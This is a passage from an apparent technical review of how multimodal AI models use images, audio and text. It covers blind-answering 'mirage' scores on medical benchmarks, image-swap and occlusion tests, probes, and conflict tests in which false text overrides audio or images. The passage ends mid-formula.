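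The mirage score does not correct for lucky guesses. MicroVQA offers up to five options, so random guessing gets about 20% right. Subtracting 20 points from GPT-5.1's accuracies with and without the image lowers the ratio from 71% to 57%. The effect is larger on VQA-RAD, where Asadi and colleagues used only yes-or-no questions. A model with 70% accuracy there would get a mirage score of 71% by guessing at random whenever the image was missing. This may be partly why medical benchmarks look so easy to answer without images.

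Asadi and colleagues also report that accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them in every case, which would put every mirage score above 50%. The counts they give for three of the models do not quite support this. Each cell shows accuracy without images, accuracy with images, and the resulting score.

| Model | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.8 / 61.5 = 71% | 43.9 / 65.5 = 67% | 47.9 / 76.0 = 63% |
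| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9 / 63.5 = 71% | 49.2 / 65.9 = 75% | 49.6 / 68.0 = 73% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1 / 68.8 = 47% | 37.9 / 77.8 = 49% | 44.6 / 81.0 = 55% |

Gemini-3-Pro fell just below 50% on two benchmarks. Of the three models, it was the most accurate with images and the least accurate without them, so a better benchmark result does not necessarily come from better guessing.

### A text-only model that outscored radiologists

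Asadi and colleagues tested how well a model could answer questions about chest X-rays using only the text of ReXVQA, a benchmark with about 696,000 multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the training questions without any images. On a private test set, the fine-tuned model outperformed every frontier multimodal model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model was released about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the questions.

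The result shows that many of ReXVQA's answers can be predicted from the wording of its questions and options, but not that the small model is competent at radiology or that the frontier models used the same clues. The small model was trained on 100,000 examples of how the benchmark phrases right and wrong options, which the radiologists presumably had not seen.

The radiologists scored higher than the AI systems on a test with fewer such clues. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) compared eight systems with two radiologists on a balanced set of 200 cases. The radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, and the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%.

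### Leaving the image out or asking for a guess

Whether the tester tells the model that the image is missing affects its accuracy. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the same questions twice, once silently omitting the image and once adding that the image had been removed and asking for a best guess with a reason. On all three benchmarks they tried, the model was less accurate when asked to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did better with silent omission in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two.

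They take this as a sign that the model works in two ways. When it answers as if there were an image, it uses hidden patterns in the benchmark, and when it is told to guess, it reasons more cautiously from the question. This is possible, but the added sentences may have changed the answers for other reasons. Blind accuracy is generally sensitive to the prompt's wording. For instance, Gemini-3-Pro did better on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that it had learned something about these datasets in training.

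Whatever the cause, the gap matters to benchmark builders, who often ask a model to guess without the image and discard the questions it gets right. This filter keeps questions that the model would have answered correctly if the prompt hadn't mentioned the missing image.

### Removing questions that models can answer blind

Asadi and colleagues therefore propose B-Clean, a way to filter an existing benchmark for a given group of models:

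1. Run every model on the whole benchmark with the images silently omitted, and list the questions each model gets right.
2. Remove every question that appears on at least one list.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training set and the removed questions, and remove whatever else it can answer.
4. Test all the models, with images, on the questions that are left.

They applied it to GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro, skipping the optional step. About a quarter of the questions in each benchmark remained: 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro. The table shows the models' accuracy with images on the full benchmarks and on the remaining questions.

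| Model | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 65.5% → 41.1% | 76.0% → 67.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% → 22.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% → 23.2% | 77.8% → 52.3% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

B-Clean also removes questions that a model guessed correctly by luck, so these drops don't measure the share of accuracy that never came from the images. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one of them would be right on $1 - 0.8^3 \approx 49\%$ of the questions, and B-Clean would remove them all. On MicroVQA, the questions that the models answered correctly without the image overlapped little more than they would by chance. If the correct answers had been independent across models, about 219 questions would have remained, close to the actual 240. Many of the removed questions therefore probably can't be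 answered reliably from the text alone. On MMMU-Pro, the same calculation gives 251 remaining questions instead of the actual 428, so the models did tend to get the same questions right.

The surviving questions are also unusual because every model answered them wrong without the image. If a question's text points to a wrong option, the model may still be more likely to choose that option when it has the image. This could help explain why GPT-5.1 got only 37 of the 240 MicroVQA questions right, when guessing would get about 48.

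Asadi and colleagues recommend B-Clean only for comparing models within the group. The cleaned benchmarks are small even for that comparison. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places in the ranking on two of them, but were only about five questions apart on one and ten on the other. Running each blind test several times, and removing only the questions that a model consistently gets right, would discard fewer questions by accident.

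Another solution is to ask the same question about images that call for opposite answers, as Goyal and colleagues did with photographs. For each of 13 findings, such as fluid around the lungs, Lotfinia and colleagues asked about 50 X-rays that showed it and 50 that did not. A text-only model that always gives the same answer for a finding will be right on exactly half of those X-rays.

### Why a high blind score does not prove that a model ignores images

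A blind test shows only what a model does without an image. A model that guesses correctly from the text alone may still use the image when it has one. To find out, the tester has to change the image and check whether the answer changes to match.

Lotfinia and colleagues did this with 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. A blind comparison alone would make the multimodal models look bad. MedGemma-27B-text, which received only the questions, scored 55.3%, ahead of the multimodal models LLaVA-Med-7B (47.9%) and Mistral-Small-4-119B (46.6%). On the 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8%, higher than every multimodal model that used the image, because it nearly always answered "yes".

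They then replaced each X-ray with one from another patient. The new X-ray had the same correct answer as the original in one run and the opposite answer in another. A model that reads X-rays well should keep its answer in the first run and change it in the second. The table shows the share of originally correct answers that changed in each run, and the share that stayed the same when the model had no image.

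| Model | Changed, same correct answer | Changed, opposite correct answer | Kept without an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% | declined to answer |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 64.3% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 86.0% |

Qwen3-VL-32B kept almost two thirds of its correct answers without an image. It was still using the image, because when the X-ray was replaced, it changed its answer nearly twice as often if the correct answer had changed than if it had stayed the same. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about equally often in both cases, so its answers did not depend on the finding in the X-ray. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question. Each model was classified the same way on a second dataset, CheXpert.

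A good result on the blind test doesn't prove that a model reads images well either. Gemma-4-26B correctly declined every question about a finding when it had no image. But when the X-ray was replaced with one that had the opposite answer, the model kept almost half of its originally correct answers, which were now wrong.

The results also depend on what replaces the image, as they do for classifiers. Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" to 30.5% of the 1,852 questions about findings when it had no image, but to none of them when given random noise. Gemma-4-26B declined to answer 840 of these questions when given noise and 1,599 when given a photograph of a cat. A tester who tries only one replacement could misjudge how often a model detects that its input is wrong.

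Some researchers vary the text and keep the image the same. Lotfinia and colleagues cite earlier work on clinical image challenges in which multimodal models became more accurate as the case descriptions became more informative. This confirms that the models use the text, but a good doctor would also benefit from a fuller history. The image swaps are needed to show whether the models used the extra text instead of the image or in addition to it.

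### Recognising such answers from inside the model

A mirage and a real description can read exactly alike, so Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for a difference in the model's internal activations. They used probes, small classifiers that take these activations as input, to examine whether a model that has an image sometimes answers as it would without one.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model used an image to answer a question, so researchers in one study used a substitute label. They ran each question with and without its image. If the two replies gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the reply with the image "mirage-like". If the model said it could not answer when the image was missing, they labelled the reply with the image "non-mirage-like". They discarded the remaining cases. To keep probes trained on these labels from just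 learning which topics produce mirages, they had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times and looked for pairs of phrasings that received opposite labels for the same image.

For Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct, a linear probe trained on these pairs was right 72.0% of the time on VQA-RAD, where guessing would give 50%, but only 57.8% on MMMU-Pro and 57.2% on MedXpertQA. A simple classifier given only the words of the reply scored 59.1%, 54.8% and 45.5% respectively. The activations therefore contain some information that the wording does not, but on two of the three benchmarks the probe is too weak to be useful in practice.

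Another probe, which used the difference between the activations with and without the image, did much better, with 96.0% accuracy on VQA-RAD and between 76% and 80% on the other two datasets. The labels come from comparing the same two runs, which may explain part of this accuracy. The probe also requires running the model a second time without the image, and with both runs available, one could simply compare the replies.

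The labels are a bigger problem. A model may process an X-ray, detect nothing abnormal, and answer "no", which is also its usual answer without an image. Ben-Levi and colleagues would label this reply mirage-like, even though it is based on the image, so their probes may partly detect questions with predictable answers.

Ben-Levi and colleagues also suggest that there are two kinds of mirage, one in which the model answers from patterns in the text and another in which it forms an internal representation of an image that does not exist. On VQA-RAD, where the questions contain few textual clues, 98% of the mirage-like replies were to questions that a person could not answer without the image, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. The probes also worked best on VQA-RAD, which would make sense if its mirages were mostly of a single kind. But separating the questions on the other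 two benchmarks by whether a person could answer them without the image did not improve the probes. Ben-Levi and colleagues present the two kinds as a hypothesis, and testing it would require changing the model's activations and seeing whether its answers change.

### Blur, occlusion and low resolution

An image can also arrive damaged. A small drop in accuracy may then mean that the model copes well with the damage, or that it hardly needed the image. The blind score helps to tell these apart, because it shows how much the image contributed in the first place:

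$$\text{share of the image's contribution lost} = \frac{\text{clean} - \text{damaged}}{\text{clean} - \text{blind}}.$$

Suppose a model scores 60% with clean images, 58% with blurred images and 55% with no images. Blurring lowers the score by only two points, but a clean image adds only five, so blurring removes 40% of the gain from the image.

Published results rarely allow this calculation, and the raw drops vary widely. *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026) tested a model on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, after degrading the photographs with blur, noise, JPEG compression or wrong exposure at three levels of severity. Before any adaptation to the damage, the model's accuracy stayed between 55.3% and 61.3%. Accuracy was higher with the strongest overexposure (60.5%) than with the mildest (56.8%), so differences of a few points in these results may not mean much.

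*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) found larger effects on the harder questions of MMMU-Pro. Strong zoom blur harmed InternVL3.5-8B most, lowering its score by 12.3 points. Resampling the image lowered Gemma3-12B's score by up to 9.9 points. Damage that looks milder to a person sometimes harmed the model more. Mild glass blur lowered Gemma3-12B's score by 8.9 points, while medium glass blur lowered it by only 4.6. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark of 14 kinds of damage on which accuracy on clean images was only weakly correlated with robustness.

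Low resolution can be a problem even when the user's image is sharp. *Res-Bench* (2025) notes that some models shrink every image to a fixed low resolution, which can distort the details needed to read text.

Covering part of an image makes the test more precise, because the tester can hide the evidence itself. Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the region where radiologists had marked the finding, and then a region of the same size elsewhere, usually its mirror image on the other side of the chest.

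| Model | Correct answers changed, marked region hidden | Correct answers changed, other region hidden |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| Image-only classifier | 6.3% | 2.8% |

Most correct answers stayed correct when the marked region was removed. The image-only classifier received no text, yet its answers changed least, so it must have relied on signs elsewhere in the X-ray. The multimodal models may have done the same, so their stable answers don't prove that they relied on the text. The models were also no more confident when a correct answer depended on the marked region than when it did not, so a user could not tell from their confidence whether they had used that region.

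When an image is badly damaged, a model may do best to decline to answer. Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to decline when an image was blank or did not fit the question, then tested it on fitting images that they had blurred. As the blur increased, the share of questions it declined rose from 22% to 75%, although it had not been trained to decline because of blur. It also declined more than a fifth of the questions with clear images.

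## Testing which modality wins when they disagree

Inputs can be intact but support different answers, as when a photograph of a flooded street has a caption about a carnival. A conflict test creates such disagreements on purpose and records which input the model's answer matches. To interpret the result, the tester has to know which answer each input supports and whether the model can find that answer from that input alone.

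### How to build a conflict test

Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, built a test for speech and text called ALME. It has 57,602 items in English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Arabic, Japanese and Chinese. Each item starts from a real recording of 1.5 to 8 seconds and its transcript, and Billa constructed the conflict in three steps:

1. A program searched the transcript for a number, an adjective, a time expression or a negation.
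2. It changed that one element and nothing else, for example from "his three daughters" to "his two daughters".
3. GPT-4.1-mini wrote a question about the changed element ("How many daughters?") with two options, one matching the recording and the other matching the altered transcript.

The model receives the recording, the altered transcript and the question. The prompt warns that the transcript may be incorrect and tells the model to answer from what it hears, so only the answer that matches the recording is correct. The test also has three controls. Audio alone shows whether the model understands the speech, the transcript alone shows whether the question is clear, and audio with the correct transcript shows how well the model does without a conflict.

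The main measure is the text dominance ratio,

$$\mathrm{TDR} = \frac{n_{\text{text}}}{n_{\text{text}} + n_{\text{audio}}},$$

where $n_{\text{text}}$ and $n_{\text{audio}}$ count the answers that match the transcript and the recording. Suppose that, out of 1,000 replies, 160 match the transcript, 830 match the recording and 10 are invalid. The ratio is $160 / 990 \approx 16\%$. Random guessing would give about 50%.

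When the model mishears a word, that error also counts as following the text, because the transcript's answer is the only wrong option. The model's error rate with audio alone gives an idea of how much this matters.

| Model | Wrong answers, audio alone | TDR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 7.3% | 23.2% |
| Ultravox v0.6 | 17.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 22.1% | 63.2% |

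All four models followed the text far more often than mishearing would explain. The ratio also varied by language. Gemini's was 8.1% in English and 31.8% in Chinese, and GPT-4o's was 11.3% in English and 42.8% in Chinese. Qwen2-Audio, however, followed the text less in Chinese than in English.

### Replacing the audio with its transcript

A high ratio might only mean that a model is bad at obeying instructions about which source to trust. To test this, Billa replaced the recording with a transcript made by the speech recogniser Whisper, so the model had two conflicting texts and the same information as before about which was reliable. Gemini followed the wrong text in 1.6% of these cases, compared with 16.6% when the other source was audio. For GPT-4o the figures were 0.9% and 23.2%. Both models can evidently follow the instruction when both sources are text.

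The comparison does not use exactly the same items, because Billa kept only the 53,747 on which Whisper got the changed element right. The other 3,855 are probably harder to hear. But even if Gemini had followed the text on all 3,855, its ratio on the 53,747 would be 10.6%, still more than six times 1.6%.

The cause of the gap is less certain. Billa suggests that models understand the speech but cannot weigh it against text as easily as they weigh one text against another. Consistent with this, Gemini answered 97.2% of the questions correctly from audio alone, compared with 93.9% from Whisper's transcripts alone, so it did not lack information. However, a model can answer a two-choice question correctly from weak evidence about a spoken word, and conflicting text may still override that evidence. Accuracy on audio alone cannot rule this out. Billa also names text-heavy training as a plausible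 contributor, but the experiments cannot separate its effects from those of architecture.

### Changing the prompt, the order or the weights

Billa tried four prompts with Gemini on the English and Japanese items.

| What the prompt tells the model | TDR |
|---|---|
| The transcript may contain errors (standard prompt) | 19.0% |
| The transcript is deliberately corrupted | 3.8% |
| Ignore the transcript completely | 7.9% |
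| The transcript may contain errors; transcribe the audio, then answer | 33.0% |

Calling the transcript corrupted worked better than telling the model to ignore it. But a model told that the transcript is corrupted can pick the other option without using the audio, so the drop to 3.8% does not prove that Gemini relied more on the audio. The warning could also make a model reject a correct transcript.

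Billa reads the rise to 33.0% as a sign that transcribing strengthens the model's reliance on text, but the prompts may be a simpler explanation. The main test's system prompt allows only an answer, a confidence value and a brief reason, in that order. If Billa kept that system prompt when asking for a transcription, Gemini had no place to write one before answering. The transcription prompt also leaves out the instruction to answer from the audio.

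The order of the inputs affects which modality some models follow. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (Cho, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt part of ALME with synthetic speech and put either the audio or the text first. Qwen2-Audio followed the text in about 70% of cases when the text came last, but in only 47% to 50% when the audio came last. Ultravox followed the text in 56% to 66% of cases, whatever the order. Even when they followed the text, the audio could still be recovered from inside both models.

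To find where Ultravox's preference for text arises, Billa fine-tuned the model's connector and language model separately on a mixture of correct and altered transcripts. For the language model, Billa used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the existing weights. The altered transcripts used for training had changed numbers and adjectives, while those used for testing had changed negations and times.

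| Version of Ultravox | TDR | Accuracy, audio alone | Accuracy, correct transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 80.1% | 85.3% |
| Connector trained | 75.9% | 53.8% | 84.5% |
| Language model trained | 25.5% | 56.3% | 86.2% |

Billa concludes that how a model resolves conflicts between audio and text seems to depend more on the language model than on the audio path. The connector result is weak evidence for this, because the model with the trained connector could barely answer from audio alone. Such a model will tend to follow the text regardless of any bias in its language model.

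Training the language model halved the ratio, but this may not mean that the model relied more on the audio. ALME's prompt for conflicts includes a warning about the transcript, while its prompt for correct transcripts does not. If Billa used the same prompts in training, the model could have learned to reject the transcript's answer whenever the warning was present. This would explain how it chose the recording's answer in 74.5% of conflicts while scoring only 56.3% on audio alone. The results by language are some evidence against such a simple rule, because the ratio fell to between 8% and 14% in the five European languages but stayed near 50% in Arabic, Japanese and Chinese.

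### False descriptions of sounds

*When Audio and Text Disagree* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) introduces MCR-Bench, which adds a full description of the sound, whereas ALME changes one word in a transcript. Its 3,000 samples cover everyday sounds, emotions in speech and vocal noises such as coughs. GPT-4o used each question and its correct answer to write one true and one false description, such as "There are people speaking" and "There are no people speaking". A third description came from an unrelated recording. The prompt includes a note that the description may be accurate, inaccurate or irrelevant, and the model must decide how to use it.

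| Model and task | Audio alone | True description | False description | Unrelated description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, everyday sounds | 87.5% | 100.0% | 1.5% | 75.5% |
| Audio-Flamingo2, everyday sounds | 68.0% | 90.4% | 35.3% | 57.5% |
| SALMONN-7B, vocal noises | 60.5% | 89.6% | 25.1% | 61.4% |
| Qwen2-Audio, emotions | 41.8% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 27.8% |

Qwen2-Audio almost always repeated the answer in the description, whether that answer was true or false. Its confidence, measured by the probability of its most likely token, was about as high with false descriptions as with true ones, so a user could not detect the conflict from the confidence score.

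Wang and colleagues measure the damage with a text influence rate. For false descriptions, this is the share of originally correct answers that become wrong. It was 98.3% for Qwen2-Audio on everyday sounds. (Their formula divides by all samples, but their published values fit only if they divided by the originally correct ones.) The rate measures how much the added text changes the answers, whereas ALME's ratio measures which source the model follows under an instruction.

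Prompts helped Qwen2-Audio much less than they had helped Gemini. An instruction to prioritise the audio raised its accuracy with false descriptions of everyday sounds from 1.5% to 1.8%. Warning the model about its bias towards text helped more, but Wang and colleagues give the resulting accuracy as 6.9% in a table and 17.4% in the main text. Fine-tuning on 1,000 mismatched samples raised accuracy with false descriptions to 42.1%, while accuracy with true descriptions fell from 100% to 90.9%. On vocal noises, which the training did not include, accuracy with false descriptions rose only from 11.8% to 17.7%.

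Tone of voice can also conflict with the words, even when the words are correct. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) describes a test of 2,000 such examples in which models often chose the label that the transcript implied.

### False descriptions of images

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, ran a similar test on ten models with 5,500 questions about photographs, documents, mathematical figures and websites. GPT-4o wrote a true and a false description for most questions, each with enough information to answer without the image. The prompt included a warning that the text might contain errors.

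Deng and colleagues' text preference ratio has the same form as ALME's. They asked the model every question once with only the image and once with only the text to find out which answer each source supports. The ratio covers only the questions on which those two answers differed. The table gives the ratio for false text.

| Model | Photographs | Documents | Mathematics | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
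| Claude Sonnet | 9.6% | 3.2% | 29.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 27.1% | 18.0% | 49.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29.2% | 37.4% | 70.2% | 3.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 85.5% | 87.8% | 84.2% | 59.2% |

LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on photographs fell from 79.5% to 28.7%, while Claude Sonnet's did not fall. So the answer to the question in the title, whether such models have "blind faith in text", depends on the model.

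The ratio leaves out answers that match neither source exactly, so it can hide a loss of accuracy. Qwen2-VL-7B followed the text in only 29.2% of the counted cases on photographs, yet its accuracy dropped from 85.5% to 50.8%. Anyone using this ratio should report accuracy as well.

The website task shows how an attacker could exploit a preference for text. The model identifies a site's brand from a screenshot and the page's HTML, and a phishing site can insert a false brand name into the HTML. Accuracy under this attack fell from 87.4% to 41.4% for Molmo-7B-D, but only from 89.7% to 86.5% for Qwen2-VL-7B.

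Deng and colleagues also found that in the LLaVA-NeXT family, the ratio on photographs fell from 85.5% at 7 billion parameters to 67.6% at 34 billion. Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text lowered its average ratio only from 16.8% to 14.2%. Text more relevant to the question had more influence, even when it had nothing to do with the image. Models tended to follow whichever source produced the more confident answer when given alone. Phi3.5 followed the text more when the text came first, the opposite of what Cho and colleagues found for Qwen2-Audio.

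### Swapped soundtracks, silence and black frames

Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025), in *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, introduced MMA-Bench, which tests video, sound and text together. They started with 20,371 clips from AudioSet, a collection of labelled YouTube videos. After automatic filtering and a manual check, they kept 658 in which a visible object clearly makes the sound. Each clip has a second version with the soundtrack of a different event, such as video of a church bell with the sound of a dog barking.

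The model answers two questions about each clip, one about what the video shows and one about what sound the clip contains, by choosing from a list of classes. Each question specifies which modality to use, so a model that answers "church bell" when asked to identify the barking is clearly wrong.

With swapped soundtracks, the models usually relied on the picture, even when the question asked about the sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro still answered 95.3% of the picture questions correctly, but its accuracy on the sound questions fell from 60.4% to 25.0%. On the same sound questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite fell from 59.2% to 4.0% and Qwen3-Omni-30B from 57.4% to 14.6%.

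Chen and colleagues tested false text by putting a caption such as "Video_caption: Vehicle" before the question while keeping the matching picture and sound. They also tried 10,000 random text tokens, a silent soundtrack and black frames. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B before and after fine-tuning with a method they developed.

| Input | Picture question | Sound question |
|---|---|---|
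| Matching picture and sound | 76.7% → 94.7% | 46.6% → 88.1% |
| Swapped soundtrack | 58.7% → 94.4% | 25.2% → 79.8% |
| False caption | 37.8% → 91.9% | 12.0% → 28.6% |
| 10,000 random tokens | 63.7% → 78.0% | 34.8% → 28.4% |
| Silence | 71.5% → 95.3% | 54.4% → 16.2% |
| Black frames | 45.3% → 8.5% | 33.7% → 82.5% |

Before fine-tuning, a false caption hurt the model's performance more than a false soundtrack did. The model also named the sound correctly more often in silence (54.4%) than with the sound playing (46.6%), presumably by inferring it from the picture.

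With black frames, the sound is the only evidence for either question, and both questions have the same correct answer. Yet the model was right 45.3% of the time when asked what it saw and 33.7% when asked what it heard, a difference of almost 12 points from the wording of the question alone.

Chen and colleagues used the same pair of questions for fine-tuning. They combined each of 1,207 matching clips with ten soundtracks from other classes, then trained the model with LoRA to answer according to the modality in the question. This made the model more accurate on both questions when the soundtrack was swapped. Its answers to picture questions also became much more resistant to false captions, although the training had not included any. On sound questions, accuracy with a false caption stayed at 28.6%, far below the 88.1% without one.

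Some of the improvement has little to do with arbitration. Accuracy on matching sounds almost doubled, so the model also got better at the task itself, which used the same kind of clips and questions in training and testing. Gains were smaller on AVHBench, a separate test of hallucinated sights and sounds, where accuracy rose from 71.7% to 79.9% on sounds that the picture suggests and from 80.7% to 85.3% on sights that the sound suggests. Accuracy at judging whether a picture and a sound belong together stayed at 49.6%.

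After fine-tuning, accuracy fell to 16.2% on the sound questions with silent audio and to 8.5% on the picture questions with black frames. This is partly an improvement, because the model infers less from the wrong channel. But these scores do not measure whether its answers would mention that the sound or picture was missing.

### Ten models, most of which prefer the image

The strongest evidence against a general preference for text comes from Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text-Dominance*. They tested ten models that accept text, images and audio, using 1,000 items in which each input comes from a different category. An item might combine the sentence "the bird is squawking" with a picture of a vehicle and the sound of a musical instrument. The question is "Which option best describes what this example is mainly about?" and each option matches one of the three inputs.

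The modality selection rate is the share of all items on which the model chooses the option for modality $m$:

$$\mathrm{MSR}(m) = \frac{n_m}{N}.$$

A model with no preference would choose each modality a third of the time. Eight of the ten models chose the image more than half the time. Gemini 3 Flash chose it in 82% of items, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the image in 72% and the text in 7%. The other two models, Qwen3-Omni-30B and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5, each chose the text in 52%. Most models chose the audio in 10% of items or fewer.

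Yan and colleagues also tested the modalities in pairs. When given only an image and text, all ten models favoured the image, including the two that had favoured text when all three inputs were present. Adding audio reversed the order of image and text for those two models, although they rarely chose the audio. A ranking of modalities from one test may therefore not hold when the number of inputs changes.

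To see where the preference forms, Yan and colleagues trained a linear probe on each layer's activations to predict which modality the model would choose. In the first 30% of the layers, the probes were right only about 30% to 55% of the time. Accuracy rose sharply between 40% and 70% of the way through the network, reaching about 90% in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, and declined somewhat near the end. The layers where a linear probe predicts the choice well may not be the layers that cause it.

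Yan and colleagues also used the same probes to detect hallucinations on other benchmarks, taking the predicted preference for a misleading modality as a warning score. On POPE, which asks about objects that are not in a picture, a hallucinated answer scored higher than a correct one 94% of the time, averaged over three models. On the other benchmarks the figure was between 72% and 89%. They measured only a correlation between the preference and the hallucinations, although they describe the preference as a cause.

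### Why the results differ

Yan and colleagues contrast their results with the text dominance of older vision-language models and see a shift between generations. But they did not run the older models on their items, so the difference could come from the test. The same model can give different results on different tests. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was one of the eight models that favoured the image in their study, yet in MMA-Bench a one-word false caption halved its accuracy on questions about the picture.

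The form of the text may explain much of this contradiction. MMA-Bench presents its text as a caption of the video, which signals that the two are related. The caption is also a class name like those among the options, so the model can copy it. Yan and colleagues avoided this by rewording each label as a sentence, and their items don't present that sentence as a description of the picture. A useful next experiment would give the same model both kinds of text with the same pictures.

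Text can also appear inside the picture. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) added misleading text to street scenes and asked models to identify the country. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the text in 37.7% of cases and GPT-4o mini in 56.8%. Gemini's rate ranged from 24.3% to 62.5% depending on the source of the photographs.

The question wording probably matters too. Asking "what this example is mainly about" may favour a picture, because people commonly treat pictures as the subject and text or sound as accompaniment. ALME's prompts instead specify which source the model should use, so it measures failures to follow an instruction rather than a preference.

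Newer models do not consistently rely less on text. Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o were misled by false text less often than the small open models in the same test, but the two groups also differ in size and training. Within one family, Qwen3-Omni-30B followed the text more often than the older Qwen2.5-Omni-7B when all three inputs conflicted. None of these tests includes a model newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they do not show how flagship models from late 2026 behave. *C³PO* (2026) found a large gap between people and Gemini 3.1 Pro on a benchmark that includes conflicts between modalities, although another model, Qwen3-Omni, graded the answers.

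*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) goes furthest in rejecting a fixed preference. The modality that models favoured changed with the dataset, the order of the inputs and the composition of the evidence, and no single factor reliably predicted it. The paper concludes that a modality preference is better understood as a product of the evaluation setup than as a property of the model. This fits the results for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and the effects of input order. It fits less well with the large differences between models on the same test, such as the 9.6% that Deng and colleagues measured for Claude Sonnet and the 85.5% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B. Those differences must come from the models, though a different test might change their size.

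Most of these tests make the text wrong and the other input right, so they cannot distinguish a model that relies on whichever input is correct from one that always ignores text. *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) describes a benchmark for the reverse case, with 5,540 text-image pairs in which the text is correct and the image is misleading. Billa suggests a similar test for audio, in which the model has to follow the text.

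### When following the text is a mistake

In ALME and MMA-Bench, the prompt specifies which source to use, so following another is an error. Yan and colleagues' items have no correct answer, so a high selection rate for text or images is not a fault. The hard cases are those in which one source is wrong but the model isn't told which.

A model that follows the text may then be making a reasonable bet. Suppose a question has two options, the text is right with probability $t$, the model reads the audio correctly with probability $a$, and the errors are independent. When the two disagree, the probability that the text is right is

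$$\frac{t(1-a)}{t(1-a) + a(1-t)}.$$

If transcripts are right 98% of the time and the model interprets the audio correctly 93% of the time, the transcript is right in about 79% of disagreements. If transcripts are right only 80% of the time, that figure falls to 23%, and the model should follow the audio. The best policy therefore depends on how reliable each source usually is. In a test where every transcript is false, a model that follows the transcripts gets every conflict wrong, even if that is the best policy in normal use.

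This defence fits the emotion results better than the results for everyday sounds. Qwen2-Audio recognised only 41.8% of emotions from the audio, so there was little reason for it to favour the audio over a description. It identified 87.5% of everyday sounds correctly, yet it still followed nearly every false description of them, even though the prompt had warned that the description might be false.

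A stronger sign of a fault is that a model follows false text about as often as true text, although it could use the image to tell them apart. On photographs, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's preference for text was 86.3% when the text was true and 85.5% when it was false. Claude Haiku's figures were 87% and 83%. A tester can make this comparison by including true descriptions among the false ones, as Deng and colleagues did.

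It also matters whether the model could have answered correctly from the other inputs. *Words Speak Louder?* (2026) studied networks built on language models that receive words, voice and face. The networks followed the words and so failed on clips where the modalities disagreed, yet the same networks solved 63% to 87% of those clips without the text. In those cases, the text kept them from using evidence they could otherwise use.

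People may also be unsure which source to trust, as Deng and colleagues point out, and they would often mention the disagreement. A forced-choice test gives a model no credit for doing so. *Tri-PvP* (2026), a test with conflicting images, audio and text, instead uses free replies and records whether each one acknowledges the conflict. It separately records whether the reply lists what all three inputs contain without choosing one, because a model can do that without noticing that they disagree. Models often miss a conflict even when asked directly. In *SIGNPOST-Bench*, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised 35.2% of the altered scenes as inconsistent, and GPT-4o mini recognised 13.9%.

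## Measuring dominance inside the model

A model that repeats a false description of a sound may have failed to recognise the sound, or may have recognised it and followed the text anyway. Both cases produce the same answer, so researchers also look inside the model. Attention weights are easy to collect but are weak evidence of what decided an answer. Attribution scores are stronger evidence because they measure how the output changes when parts of the input are hidden. The strongest evidence comes from changing one thing in the input or the model's activations and checking whether the answer changes.

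### Two attention indices

In an attention layer, each token takes in a weighted mixture of information from earlier tokens, with weights that sum to 1. Wu and colleagues, in *When Language Overrules*, average these weights over the tokens a model generates. Let $A_T$ be the attention that goes to the text tokens $T$, and $A_O$ the attention that goes to all other input tokens $O$. The Modality Dominance Index (MDI) compares the average per token:

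$$\mathrm{MDI} = \frac{A_T / |T|}{A_O / |O|}.$$

The Attention Efficiency Index (AEI) divides text's share of the attention by its share of the tokens:

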